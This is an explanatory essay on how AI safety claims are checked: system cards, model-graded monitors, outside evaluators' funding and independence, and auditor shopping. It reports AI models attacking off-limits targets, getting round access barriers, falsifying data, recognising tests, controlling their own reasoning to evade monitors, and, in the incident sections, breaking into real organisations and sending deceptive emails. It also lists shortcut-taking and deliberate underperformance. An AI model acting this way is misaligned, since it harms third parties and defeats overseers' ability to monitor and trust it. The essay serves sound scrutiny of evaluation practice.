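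This reasoning is sensible if the earlier verdict was sound and the two models are similar in the ways that matter, but both conditions need checking. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays that the model matches Fable 5 on many evaluations and beats it on some, so the comparison depends heavily on the word "overall". He adds that Opus 5 is weaker at the most worrying tasks, such as hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. That supports Anthropic's comparison on misuse, but is less informative about whether Opus 5 would misbehave on its own.

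Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports Anthropic's verdict on that model's risk as "unchanged" from two previous reports, which means very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. To check the earlier verdict, a reader has to go back through a chain of documents. Small increases in risk could go unnoticed across such a chain. If each of ten releases were 20% riskier than the one before, and the tests couldn't detect a difference that small, the risk would grow about sixfold while the developer truthfully reported no visible change in every card. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection, saying that he expects the true risk to keep rising until something happens and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

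He also describes a case in which two of Anthropic's measurements conflicted. Opus 4.8 showed more signs than recent models of knowing that it was in a test, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It may well have been right, since it knows both instruments better than outsiders do. But choosing which measurement to believe is a judgment, and a favourable verdict can depend on it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had already warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5, although he agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6.

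OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the launch, also gives its verdict on alignment as a comparison: "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". In one of the tests behind this claim, OpenAI planted an off-limits target next to very difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. These are large differences, and OpenAI built the second test after it had finished training Astra. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the caveats in the full card to stress that a test without failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. The overview doesn't attach that caveat to its claim.

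### When models are the judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models. For the largest alignment test in its card, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and Sol redo the last step of each. A language model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor then rated each run for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and Sol received 73, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that Astra had "roughly half as many flags".

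OpenAI used a model, Sol, to judge whether the simulation was realistic. It showed Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. It would have scored 50% if it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was good but imperfect.

Using a monitor makes sense because people could hardly read more than 100,000 runs before a release, and a monitor that is equally lenient towards both models will still rank them correctly. The comparison is skewed if the monitor misses a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than of the other's. In this test, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information.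 If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows its monitors' true catch rates. This matters because OpenAI cites Astra's better alignment as its reason for releasing the model, even though the model has become harder to monitor. If the alignment results depend on monitoring, that argument is partly circular. It isn't entirely circular, because the planted-target test counts what the models did, regardless of what they wrote. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack that target, a monitor that could see the model's actions caught every successful attack.

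A similar doubt affects OpenAI's check for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this in 9.6% of the simulated runs and Sol's in 2.8%. OpenAI left out the runs in which either model showed it and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning may also notice a test without mentioning it. To address this, people could read all 107 serious flags and a random sample of the other runs, and OpenAI could publish how often they agreed with the monitor. The card gives no such comparison for this test.

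### How system cards use outside testers

Both companies cite outsiders. OpenAI summarises the work of several in the Astra card, and describes their access in varying detail.

| Tester | What it tested | Access the card describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (Sol: 36 of 100) |
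| UK AISI | Out-of-scope attacks; ability to evade monitoring | "Limited" time for the monitoring tests | Malicious actions in simulated hacking challenges |
| SecureBio | Biology | Versions with and without safeguards | Its highest scores yet on two virology tests |
| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated environments without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 challenges (Sol: 34) |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in files and websites | A version with safeguards on | Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 tries (Sol: 27.0%) |
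| Four unnamed firms | Ways round the safeguards | An interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No attack that met OpenAI's criteria |

The testers' caveats are often more informative than their scores. Apollo's figures make Astra look far more honest than Sol, but Astra showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore thought that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. AISI said it hadn't tested whether Astra successfully evades monitors, and made no claim about how well people can monitor it overall. OpenAI deserves credit for printing both statements, because someone who saw only that Apollo and AISI had "tested the model" would probably take it as an endorsement.

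AISI also found that its result depended on the wording of its instructions. When they didn't mention internet access, Astra made out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs. When they explicitly banned it, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI couldn't yet determine how much this had influenced its behavior.

Readers can best check an outsider's part in a card when the outsider publishes its own account. SecureBio, for instance, disclosed that its testing time was shortened, which the card doesn't mention. By contrast, readers can't question the four unnamed firms about their work. Those firms found no serious way around the safeguards, whereas OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then fixed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the firms tested before or after the fixes, and a clean result would mean much more if they had started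 before.

OpenAI described the outside testing of an earlier model, o3, in a questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as testers, and said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. OpenAI was reporting on itself, and publication by a nonprofit doesn't confirm its answers, but the named testers can object if any are false.

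### What developers think good outside testing looks like

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can bring their own methods and supply missing expertise. It recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to its members. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons and adds that outsiders protect against blind spots. It also says the company hopes external testing will foster trust in its evaluations.

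OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives more practical advice. It mainly recommends that a report state which kind of claim the evaluation tests: the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model. Each needs a different harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the chance to retry. An evaluator should use the best harness available to find a model's limits, but give both models the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, to compare them fairly. Results also depend on how much text a model can process and produce. When AISI raised that limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A score from such a test is a lower bound, and OpenAI wants reports to label it as one.

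The playbook also lists ways in which a score can mislead:

- The model finds a shortcut that earns credit without doing the work.
- It refuses tasks that it could have done.
- It has seen the answers in training or finds them online.
- The task is broken, for example because a file is missing.
- The model underperforms on purpose.

Checking for shortcuts can change an evaluation's result a lot. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the successes that came from shortcuts.

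OpenAI follows much of this advice in the Astra card. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that.

The playbook is about whether a test is sound. It calls good evaluations "independent" but has no rules about who pays the evaluator, who may edit its report or how many days it gets with the model. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This probably produces better tests, but it also gives the developer influence over their design. OpenAI leaves tests of misalignment for future work, so the playbook doesn't cover the kind of evidence behind claims that a model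 is "better aligned". These omissions will matter more if the playbook shapes official standards, as OpenAI hopes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the playbook's list of things to disclose and presents it as a basis for such standards.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers have advantages as evaluators. OpenAI's own attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outside interfaces don't show, so they could see why an attack had failed and adapt it. One part of their automated search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The company could also build tests from its employees' real tasks and from bugs in its own research. It wasn't limited to three days, as Apollo was, and could examine interim versions of the model and fix problems before release. Some material is also dangerous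 to share. OpenAI's biological threat scenarios each concern a particular pathogen and type of attacker, and it showed them only to selected outsiders.

The argument from expertise is weaker, at least in biology. SecureBio supplied the virology questions, other companies and academic researchers supplied unpublished laboratory data, and outside experts helped set the thresholds. The developer does have more access and time, but that is because it decides who else gets them. These advantages are a strong reason for developers to test their own models, but a much weaker reason for the public to accept their summaries.

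*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests a compromise in which developers hand their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and share the results while keeping the questions secret. It names Anthropic's tests of misbehaviour by AI agents and the private part of OpenAI's GDPval test as candidates. This would address the worry about secrecy fairly well, and it would show whether a developer's model does unusually well on the developer's own test. But the outside organisations would still lack the months of experience with a model that an internal team has.

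### Findings against the company's interest

Developers do publish results that embarrass them. The most damaging one in the Astra documents is probably the decline in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning could also hide things in it. AISI found the same trend with its own test, 93% against 48%, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI alone for this result.

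The admission is damaging because OpenAI's safeguards use the same kind of monitoring. The company included it in the launch summary as well as deep in the card. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

Other admissions were less damaging. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the standing instructions on claude.ai had largely fixed the problem. Those changes protect people who use claude.ai, but not necessarily people who use other products built on the model. Anthropic was still working on the problem in training.

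Some corrections concern facts that only the company could know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. According to a November 2025 correction, the company had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles. The scores came from a separate set that the model hadn't trained on, so the mistake probably did little harm. But outsiders couldn't easily have found it, because they can't see what Anthropic trains on.

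## How do outside evaluators vouch for their independence?

Outside evaluators can praise themselves as freely as developers do. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls its Frontier Risk Report the "most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risks to date. Its president, Chris Painter, has called the organisation "humanity's preparedness team", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Neither phrase gives a reader much to check. An older METR statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, is more helpful. In it, METR said that it had piloted only "informal" procedures with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no formal arrangements with them.

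Many evaluators also publish rules about who may pay them, what they may publish and how they handle conflicts of interest. Those rules are better evidence of independence than praise, because somebody could later show that the evaluator had broken them.

### What evaluators promise

The table compares seven evaluators. Apollo Research tests models for deception, FAR.AI researches AI safety, and Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do. The company Irregular runs hacking tests for developers. Most of the terms come from the evaluators' own pages, including Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* and Epoch AI's *Funders*. A dash means that a point is unclear from the evaluator's published terms and from press reports about it.

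| Evaluator | Legal form and main funders | Payment from developers, and any cap | Free computing or model use | Publication | Holdings and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; foundations, individuals, UK AISI | None | "Significant free tokens" | At Anthropic, needs no approval but must accept narrow redactions | Promises to reduce conflicts and disclose the rest |
| Apollo Research | — | Generally fair market value, whatever the result; no cap in its policy | — | Redacts sensitive information | Staff with a financial interest in the evaluated organisation sit out |
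| Transluce | Nonprofit; mostly philanthropy | Earns about 20% of its funding, from customers of all kinds | — | Develops its tools in public | — |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit; mostly philanthropy | Market rates where practical; at most 10% of annual revenue | — | Keeps the right to publish anything that isn't confidential | — |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit; mostly Coefficient Giving | Charges at least what consultants do; no stated cap | — | Looks for full editorial independence | Itself owns AI and chip stocks |
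| Irregular | Company | Works for developers under contract | — | — | — |
| UK AISI | Government institute; taxpayers | — | — | Published a technical report on its own test incident | — |

Apollo dated its policy 26 November 2025. METR, FAR.AI and Epoch publish theirs on undated web pages, although Epoch's list of grants runs to October 2026 and FAR.AI's newest tax return covers 2024. The evaluators can change these pages at any time, so saving a copy would help a reader hold them to their promises.

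### Refusing developers' money

METR takes no money from AI companies, and according to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Without that rule, a developer's wealthy staff could fund METR privately while the developer truthfully said it had paid nothing. As worded, the rule doesn't cover former employees who still own shares.

METR does accept free tokens to use the companies' models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, which saves it money on ordinary work. METR doesn't put a value on the tokens, but if 40 people each used $2,000 worth a month, the total would be just under $1 million a year. METR could now afford to pay that itself. On 14 August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to the summary in its *Updates*. CNBC (2026) found total contributions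 of $13.6 million for 2024 in METR's most recent tax filing.

The new figure is about five times the old one, but the two aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, whereas the $13.6 million is a single year's contributions. The change is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers. Money is no longer its main constraint, and a developer would gain little by threatening to withdraw the free tokens.

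METR can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer. METR's *Featured Research* marks each of the organisation's published risk assessments as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Of 22 assessments up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR would therefore lose most of the models it currently assesses if the large American developers stopped cooperating.

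METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. In it, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced how it designed the process. It set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. It also removed some supporting details without marking the gap in the text.

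METR also offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a right to withdraw without the public knowing. Four companies appear in the published report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth agreed to take part and then withdrew. If the companies with the most to hide were the most likely to withdraw, the report would make the industry look better than it is. METR did keep the final say over the text, since it sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a notice and didn't ask for their approval.

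These admissions are strong evidence that METR is candid, because hardly any outsiders could have discovered what it admitted. They are also the best evidence that refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent, since METR took no fee from any of the four companies and still softened its report to stay on good terms with them.

Donors can also bias an evaluator. Many of METR's donors presumably give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so METR may have a reason to produce alarming results. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that some of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about such a catastrophe. The article also reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. That criticism raises a different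 suspicion, that METR favours a particular developer.

METR's record is some evidence against both. In a randomised trial, it found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that makes AI look less powerful. In March 2026, one of its employees reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The second example is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had agreed to the exercise and could repair the flaws. Publishing a finding that a developer had tried to suppress would be stronger evidence.

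### Charging developers a fee

Apollo takes nearly the opposite view of payment. It argues that evaluation should resemble older, larger industries in which professionals charge for their work, and it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses contracts in which its pay depends on the outcome. It also turns down grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

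In its earlier *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research argued that outside auditors' incentives are closer to the public's than those of a developer's own auditors. It said outsiders have no direct profit motive to speed up AI, while in-house auditors may go easy on colleagues whose work they would be delaying. It acknowledged that outsiders also have "some perverse incentives" but put off discussing them.

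Repeat business is probably the most important of these. Suppose a developer is worth $1 million a year to an evaluator, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client from 10% to 30%. The report costs the evaluator an average of $200,000 a year, even though each contract pays the same whatever the evaluator finds. Apollo's ban on outcome-dependent pay doesn't address this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

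FAR.AI tries to limit its financial dependence on AI developers. Its policy confirms the widely reported rule that for-profit AI developers may together provide at most 10% of its total annual revenue. The cap includes money from charities that act on a developer's behalf, so developers cannot use them to get around it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, a risk that a cap like this directly addresses.

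The cap offers limited protection. It is a percentage of revenue, so the amount FAR.AI can accept from developers rises as its donations grow, from $1 million on revenue of $10 million to $3 million on revenue of $30 million. One developer could supply the whole amount. The staff who do the paid work might also depend on it far more than the organisation does, if losing the client meant closing their team.

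FAR.AI's publication terms give readers less assurance than its financial terms do. It keeps the right to publish insights that aren't confidential, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It will withhold a finding, such as an unpatched vulnerability, to prevent harm, but not to protect a company from its competitors. However, it also signs non-disclosure agreements, and acknowledges that they often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. An evaluator bound by such an agreement can reach an honest verdict that the public never learns. FAR.AI promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on models that are already public.

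Earned revenue made up about 20% of Transluce's funding when it wrote an undated fundraising page on the donation site Manifund. Transluce was seeking $11 million for the year and hoped to grow that revenue into "a sustainable business". It doesn't say how much of the revenue comes from developers, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used its software for analysing AI agents. Transluce also mentions endorsements from an OpenAI co-founder and an Anthropic researcher. Both men know the field, so their endorsements are decent evidence that its work is good, but not that it is independent, because they work for companies that Transluce may have to criticise.

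Epoch AI gives the most detailed account of its money. It lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing the mathematics test FrontierMath for OpenAI. It also names its donors, with dates and almost always amounts. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations listed since 2022. Coefficient Giving isn't an AI developer, so a cap like FAR.AI's wouldn't restrict its donations, but Epoch could hardly continue at its present size without them.

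Epoch also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, explaining that they will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. An organisation that measures AI progress therefore makes money when investors become more optimistic about AI. The hedge is still reasonable, since Epoch's workload may grow with the industry, and a single test result would hardly move a diversified portfolio. Apollo would keep an employee with such an interest away from an evaluation of the company concerned. Epoch can't recuse itself from its own work, but readers at least know about the investments.

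### What tax filings and contracts can confirm

American charities must publicly disclose their annual tax return, Form 990, which shows their total income. FAR.AI posts its returns for 2022 to 2024 on its website. Returns come out late, so METR's $71 million can't appear in one before 2027. The public versions generally leave out donors' names, but large foundations list the grants they make in their own returns. A reader could therefore confirm a foundation's gift to METR by checking the foundation's return, but would have to take METR's word about most individual donors.

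A charity's tax return separates donations from money earned for services, which allows a partial check of FAR.AI's 10% cap on revenue from developers. If FAR.AI's service income is under 10% of its revenue, its fees from developers must be too. If the share is higher, the return alone isn't enough to check the cap, because governments and other nonprofits may also be paying clients. FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and a reader could compare that figure with the return for the same year. A tax return might not show the free tokens that METR receives, and it would not show how much METR needs its access to unreleased models.

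Other promises depend on contracts that only the parties have seen. Outsiders can't confirm that Apollo's pay never depends on its findings, or that FAR.AI turned down restrictive contracts, unless one side publishes the documents. It helps when the developer also describes the terms, because the evaluator can object if the description is false. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic has said it can't veto METR's findings and can only require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

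Some of the facts relevant to an evaluator's independence are confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its funding and its relationships with developers as well as to technical material. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's model they are testing, and they use code names. These precautions are sensible for anyone trusted with unreleased models, but they also mean that most of METR's employees couldn't contradict a misleading account of a project at that level.

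Personal holdings are the hardest thing to check. Apollo's rule that people with a financial interest must sit out an evaluation is a good one, but outsiders don't know who owns what, and they normally can't tell from a report whether anyone stepped aside. Evaluators could easily fix part of this by stating in each report how many people they recused and why.

### How Irregular handled its own failures

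How an evaluator behaves when its own work goes wrong is a better test of its independence than its policies. Irregular faced that test in the summer of 2026, when three developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises run by Irregular. Anthropic reported at the end of July that its models had compromised three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. OpenAI acknowledged a similar case involving one website. Meta disclosed a case involving its Muse Spark 1.1 model on 6 August, according to The Next Web (2026).

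All three companies blamed Irregular for leaving its test environment connected to the internet. Meta said it had told its model to attack a fictitious company, but the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, a model obtained credentials from a real company and reached one of its live databases, and malicious code from another test ran on 15 real systems. The Next Web groups these events with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* treats them separately, which is more accurate because the models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a closed environment, while Irregular's was already connected to the internet.

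Irregular didn't deny the error. In a statement reported on 7 August in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the company stressed that the incidents weren't a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no "current open issues". When The Record asked whether any other clients had had the problem, a spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that the company couldn't give details.

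Later in August, Irregular published what it called the key findings of its investigation. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* found nothing in them that the developers hadn't already disclosed. Irregular still gave no total, only terms such as "several" and "a handful". It argued that the known cases weren't "materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario, but later in the findings it referred to "many different incidents by multiple organizations". It also reported no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems. That may well be true, but its customers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the break-ins were at other organisations.

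Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular had given three explanations for the mix-up over the fictitious company's name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the fact that someone can register a matching address after the evaluator has designed the test. Irregular proposed to keep rechecking its test environments, which in his view would directly address only the third. He added that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

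UK AISI had its own incident at about the same time. During a test with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake online identities, put malicious code into a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. AISI published a technical report in which it named the models, gave the number of incidents and said when it had detected them. It also committed to an independent review. Its spokesperson said that the investigation had found no harm and that AISI had notified those affected. Irregular did not say in its findings whether it had notified anyone.

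METR published a shorter statement on 31 August, saying that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties and promising a more detailed update. It also disclosed two attacks on itself in the post (METR, 2026). Someone had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, and attackers later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it took about five months to disclose the first attack.

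None of this shows that Irregular favoured its clients when it scored their models, because an unbiased firm can also make a configuration mistake. Avoiding the mistake wouldn't have shown that Irregular was unbiased either. The episode does reflect badly on Irregular's care, since the same error affected three clients, and fairly badly on its candour. Irregular may have had reasons to say little, such as confidentiality agreements or fear of being sued, and AISI had fewer customers to worry about. But whether an evaluator volunteers bad news matters to readers who depend on its reports, whatever its reasons for silence.

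People want outside evaluators because a developer may hide what went wrong in its own tests, but here the roles were reversed and the developers supplied nearly all the facts. They had an interest in doing so, because a contractor's mistake sounds better than a dangerous model. Irregular also did not quickly lose business. OpenAI published Irregular's hacking results in the Astra system card on 3 September, less than a month after the disclosures.

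### Government evaluators

A government institute seems to avoid the problem of payment, since taxpayers fund it and it has no shareholders. It can also risk embarrassing a developer. AISI embarrassed one by reporting how often Astra attacked targets outside the limits of a test, and it embarrassed itself with the report on Mythos 5. But it still relies on developers for access, and it had only limited time to test how well people can monitor Astra.

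The larger worry is that an institute works for a government with its own interests. AI companies bring investment, tax revenue and military advantages, so a government may not want to hear that its leading developer has built something unsafe. CNBC reported in October 2026 that President Trump intended to leave AI companies largely to police themselves and didn't want to impede an industry that was driving the economy and the stock market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, answers to the same administration, though its staff may be entirely fair.

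Politicians can influence what the public learns by deciding what the institute tests, even if they never alter a result. In August 2026, Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) reported that the White House planned to exclude open models, which anyone can download and modify, from its framework for testing advanced AI. There may be practical arguments for this, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. But CAISI could then test every model within the framework accurately and still have no findings on open models.

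Governments can also give up control over who sees the results. When CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, took on Scale AI as an evaluator in 2025, it agreed that developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presents this arrangement as a convenience. It also meant that developers could keep bad results private and still say, when they did well, that they had passed a test designed with a government institute.

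National interest might make an evaluator too harsh as well as too lenient. A government has reason to find faults in a rival country's models, and some of those faults will be real, but it may search less hard for faults in domestic models. An institute could guard against this suspicion by publishing its test plan in advance, running the same tests with the same effort on domestic and foreign models, and releasing both sets of results on a date that ministers can't change.

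## Where do conflicts of interest arise?

A conflict of interest can change a finding only by influencing someone's decision. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. It helps to divide a safety evaluation a little further, because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries, and someone has to decide what to make public.

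- Choice of tests: an evaluator that tests a model only for hacking can't find a danger in biology.
- Effort: if a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, one attempt will probably show nothing, but 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success.
- Threshold: a score of 55 is alarming if the limit is 50 and reassuring if the limit is 60.
- Wording: "we found no evidence of sabotage" and "we couldn't rule out sabotage" may describe the same data.
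- Publication: the evaluator or the developer can delay a finding, cut it or drop it.

All of this can happen without anyone reporting a false number, so a reader who checks only the data won't notice it. The table shows which decisions each kind of tie seems most likely to affect.

| Tie | Finding it favours | Decisions most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Reassuring | Threshold, wording |
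| Access that the developer can withdraw | Reassuring | Choice of tests, effort, publication |
| Free computing | Reassuring, weakly | Effort, wording |
| Shares in a developer | Reassuring about that developer, harsh on its rivals | Threshold, publication |
| Staff who move between evaluators and developers | Usually reassuring | Effort, wording |
| Shared funders and friends | Either | Choice of tests, wording |
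| Other services for sale | Reassuring about customers, alarming about whatever the product fixes | Choice of tests, wording |
| Commitment to a view about AI risk | Either | Choice of tests, effort, wording |

A tie shows that an evaluator had a reason to shade a finding. It doesn't show that the evaluator did so.

### Fees

After a test has run, a developer that pays for the evaluation can more easily ask for milder wording in the report, or argue that the evaluator set the limit too low, than change the score. These are matters of judgment, so an evaluator that gives way can feel it was just being reasonable.

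Koivula and Tlaie worry about both payment itself and regular contracts with a single company. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Stein and colleagues similarly describe an auditor chosen by the audited firm as "lenient for re-selection", whereas one appointed by a public body has to show quality to be appointed again. They took these descriptions from the literature on other industries and call them idealised, so the descriptions are predictions about AI auditors rather than measurements of them.

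### Auditor shopping

A developer can exploit its power to choose auditors even if every auditor is honest. The strict auditor from the earlier arithmetic passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If a reader is 70% confident that a system is safe, a pass from one such auditor raises that confidence to about 92%.

Now suppose the developer can hire three of these auditors privately and show the public only a favourable verdict. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe system fails all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. It therefore gets at least one pass 49% of the time. A safe system almost always gets one. The reader's belief after seeing a pass should be:

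*0.7 × 0.9999 / (0.7 × 0.9999 + 0.3 × 0.488) ≈ 83%*

The published certificate is the same in both cases, but it is worth much less in the second, and less still as the number of auditors grows.

| Auditors the developer can try | Unsafe systems that get at least one pass | Belief in safety after one published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | about 92% |
| 3 | 49% | about 83% |
| 5 | 67% | about 78% |
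| 10 | 89% | about 72% |

Three audits would be very informative if the developer had to publish every verdict. Three passes would raise belief in safety to more than 99%, two passes and a fail would raise it to about 77%, and one pass and two fails would cut it to about 4%. A reader who is shown only one pass can't tell which of these happened, and 83% is an average over all three cases.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the auditors make independent mistakes. If all three used the same questions and made the same errors, the second and third would give an unsafe system no extra chance of passing, and confidence in a pass would return to 92%. So using varied methods makes a full set of verdicts more informative, but also makes shopping for a pass more effective.

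A developer that already knew which auditor was lenient could hire that one, and would have no hidden fails for anyone to discover later. A pass from the lenient auditor in the earlier table should raise belief only to about 73%. Developers could have Scale AI test their models and then keep the results from the government. Those terms made it possible to shop for a favorable result, though they aren't evidence that any developer did.

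### Access and free computing

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs the developer to give it access, and that access most directly affects how much effort it can put into testing. TechCrunch reported that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with an earlier model. METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more effort to draw out their abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A short test, whatever the reason for it, tends to make a model look less capable and therefore less dangerous.

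An evaluator might also avoid a test that the developer would dislike, so as to be invited back. OpenAI's answer is that it sets up these evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. This protects an evaluator's choice of method, but it doesn't help if the method needs material that the developer won't hand over.

Apollo Research had a public dispute of this kind with OpenAI in December 2026. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of Apollo's evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*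 (2026), neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell who was right. Apollo's willingness to complain is some evidence that it wasn't captive. Chen's reply also shows the risk of complaining, since OpenAI felt misrepresented and was still deciding how much more Apollo would see.

Developers that grant access also gain a say over what is published. In METR's study of four companies' internal agents, the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that, according to METR, OpenAI redacted some findings from a later pilot. The charity Open Philanthropy, which funds work on evaluations, expects tighter security to make access even harder to get. If so, evaluators will depend more on the developers that grant it.

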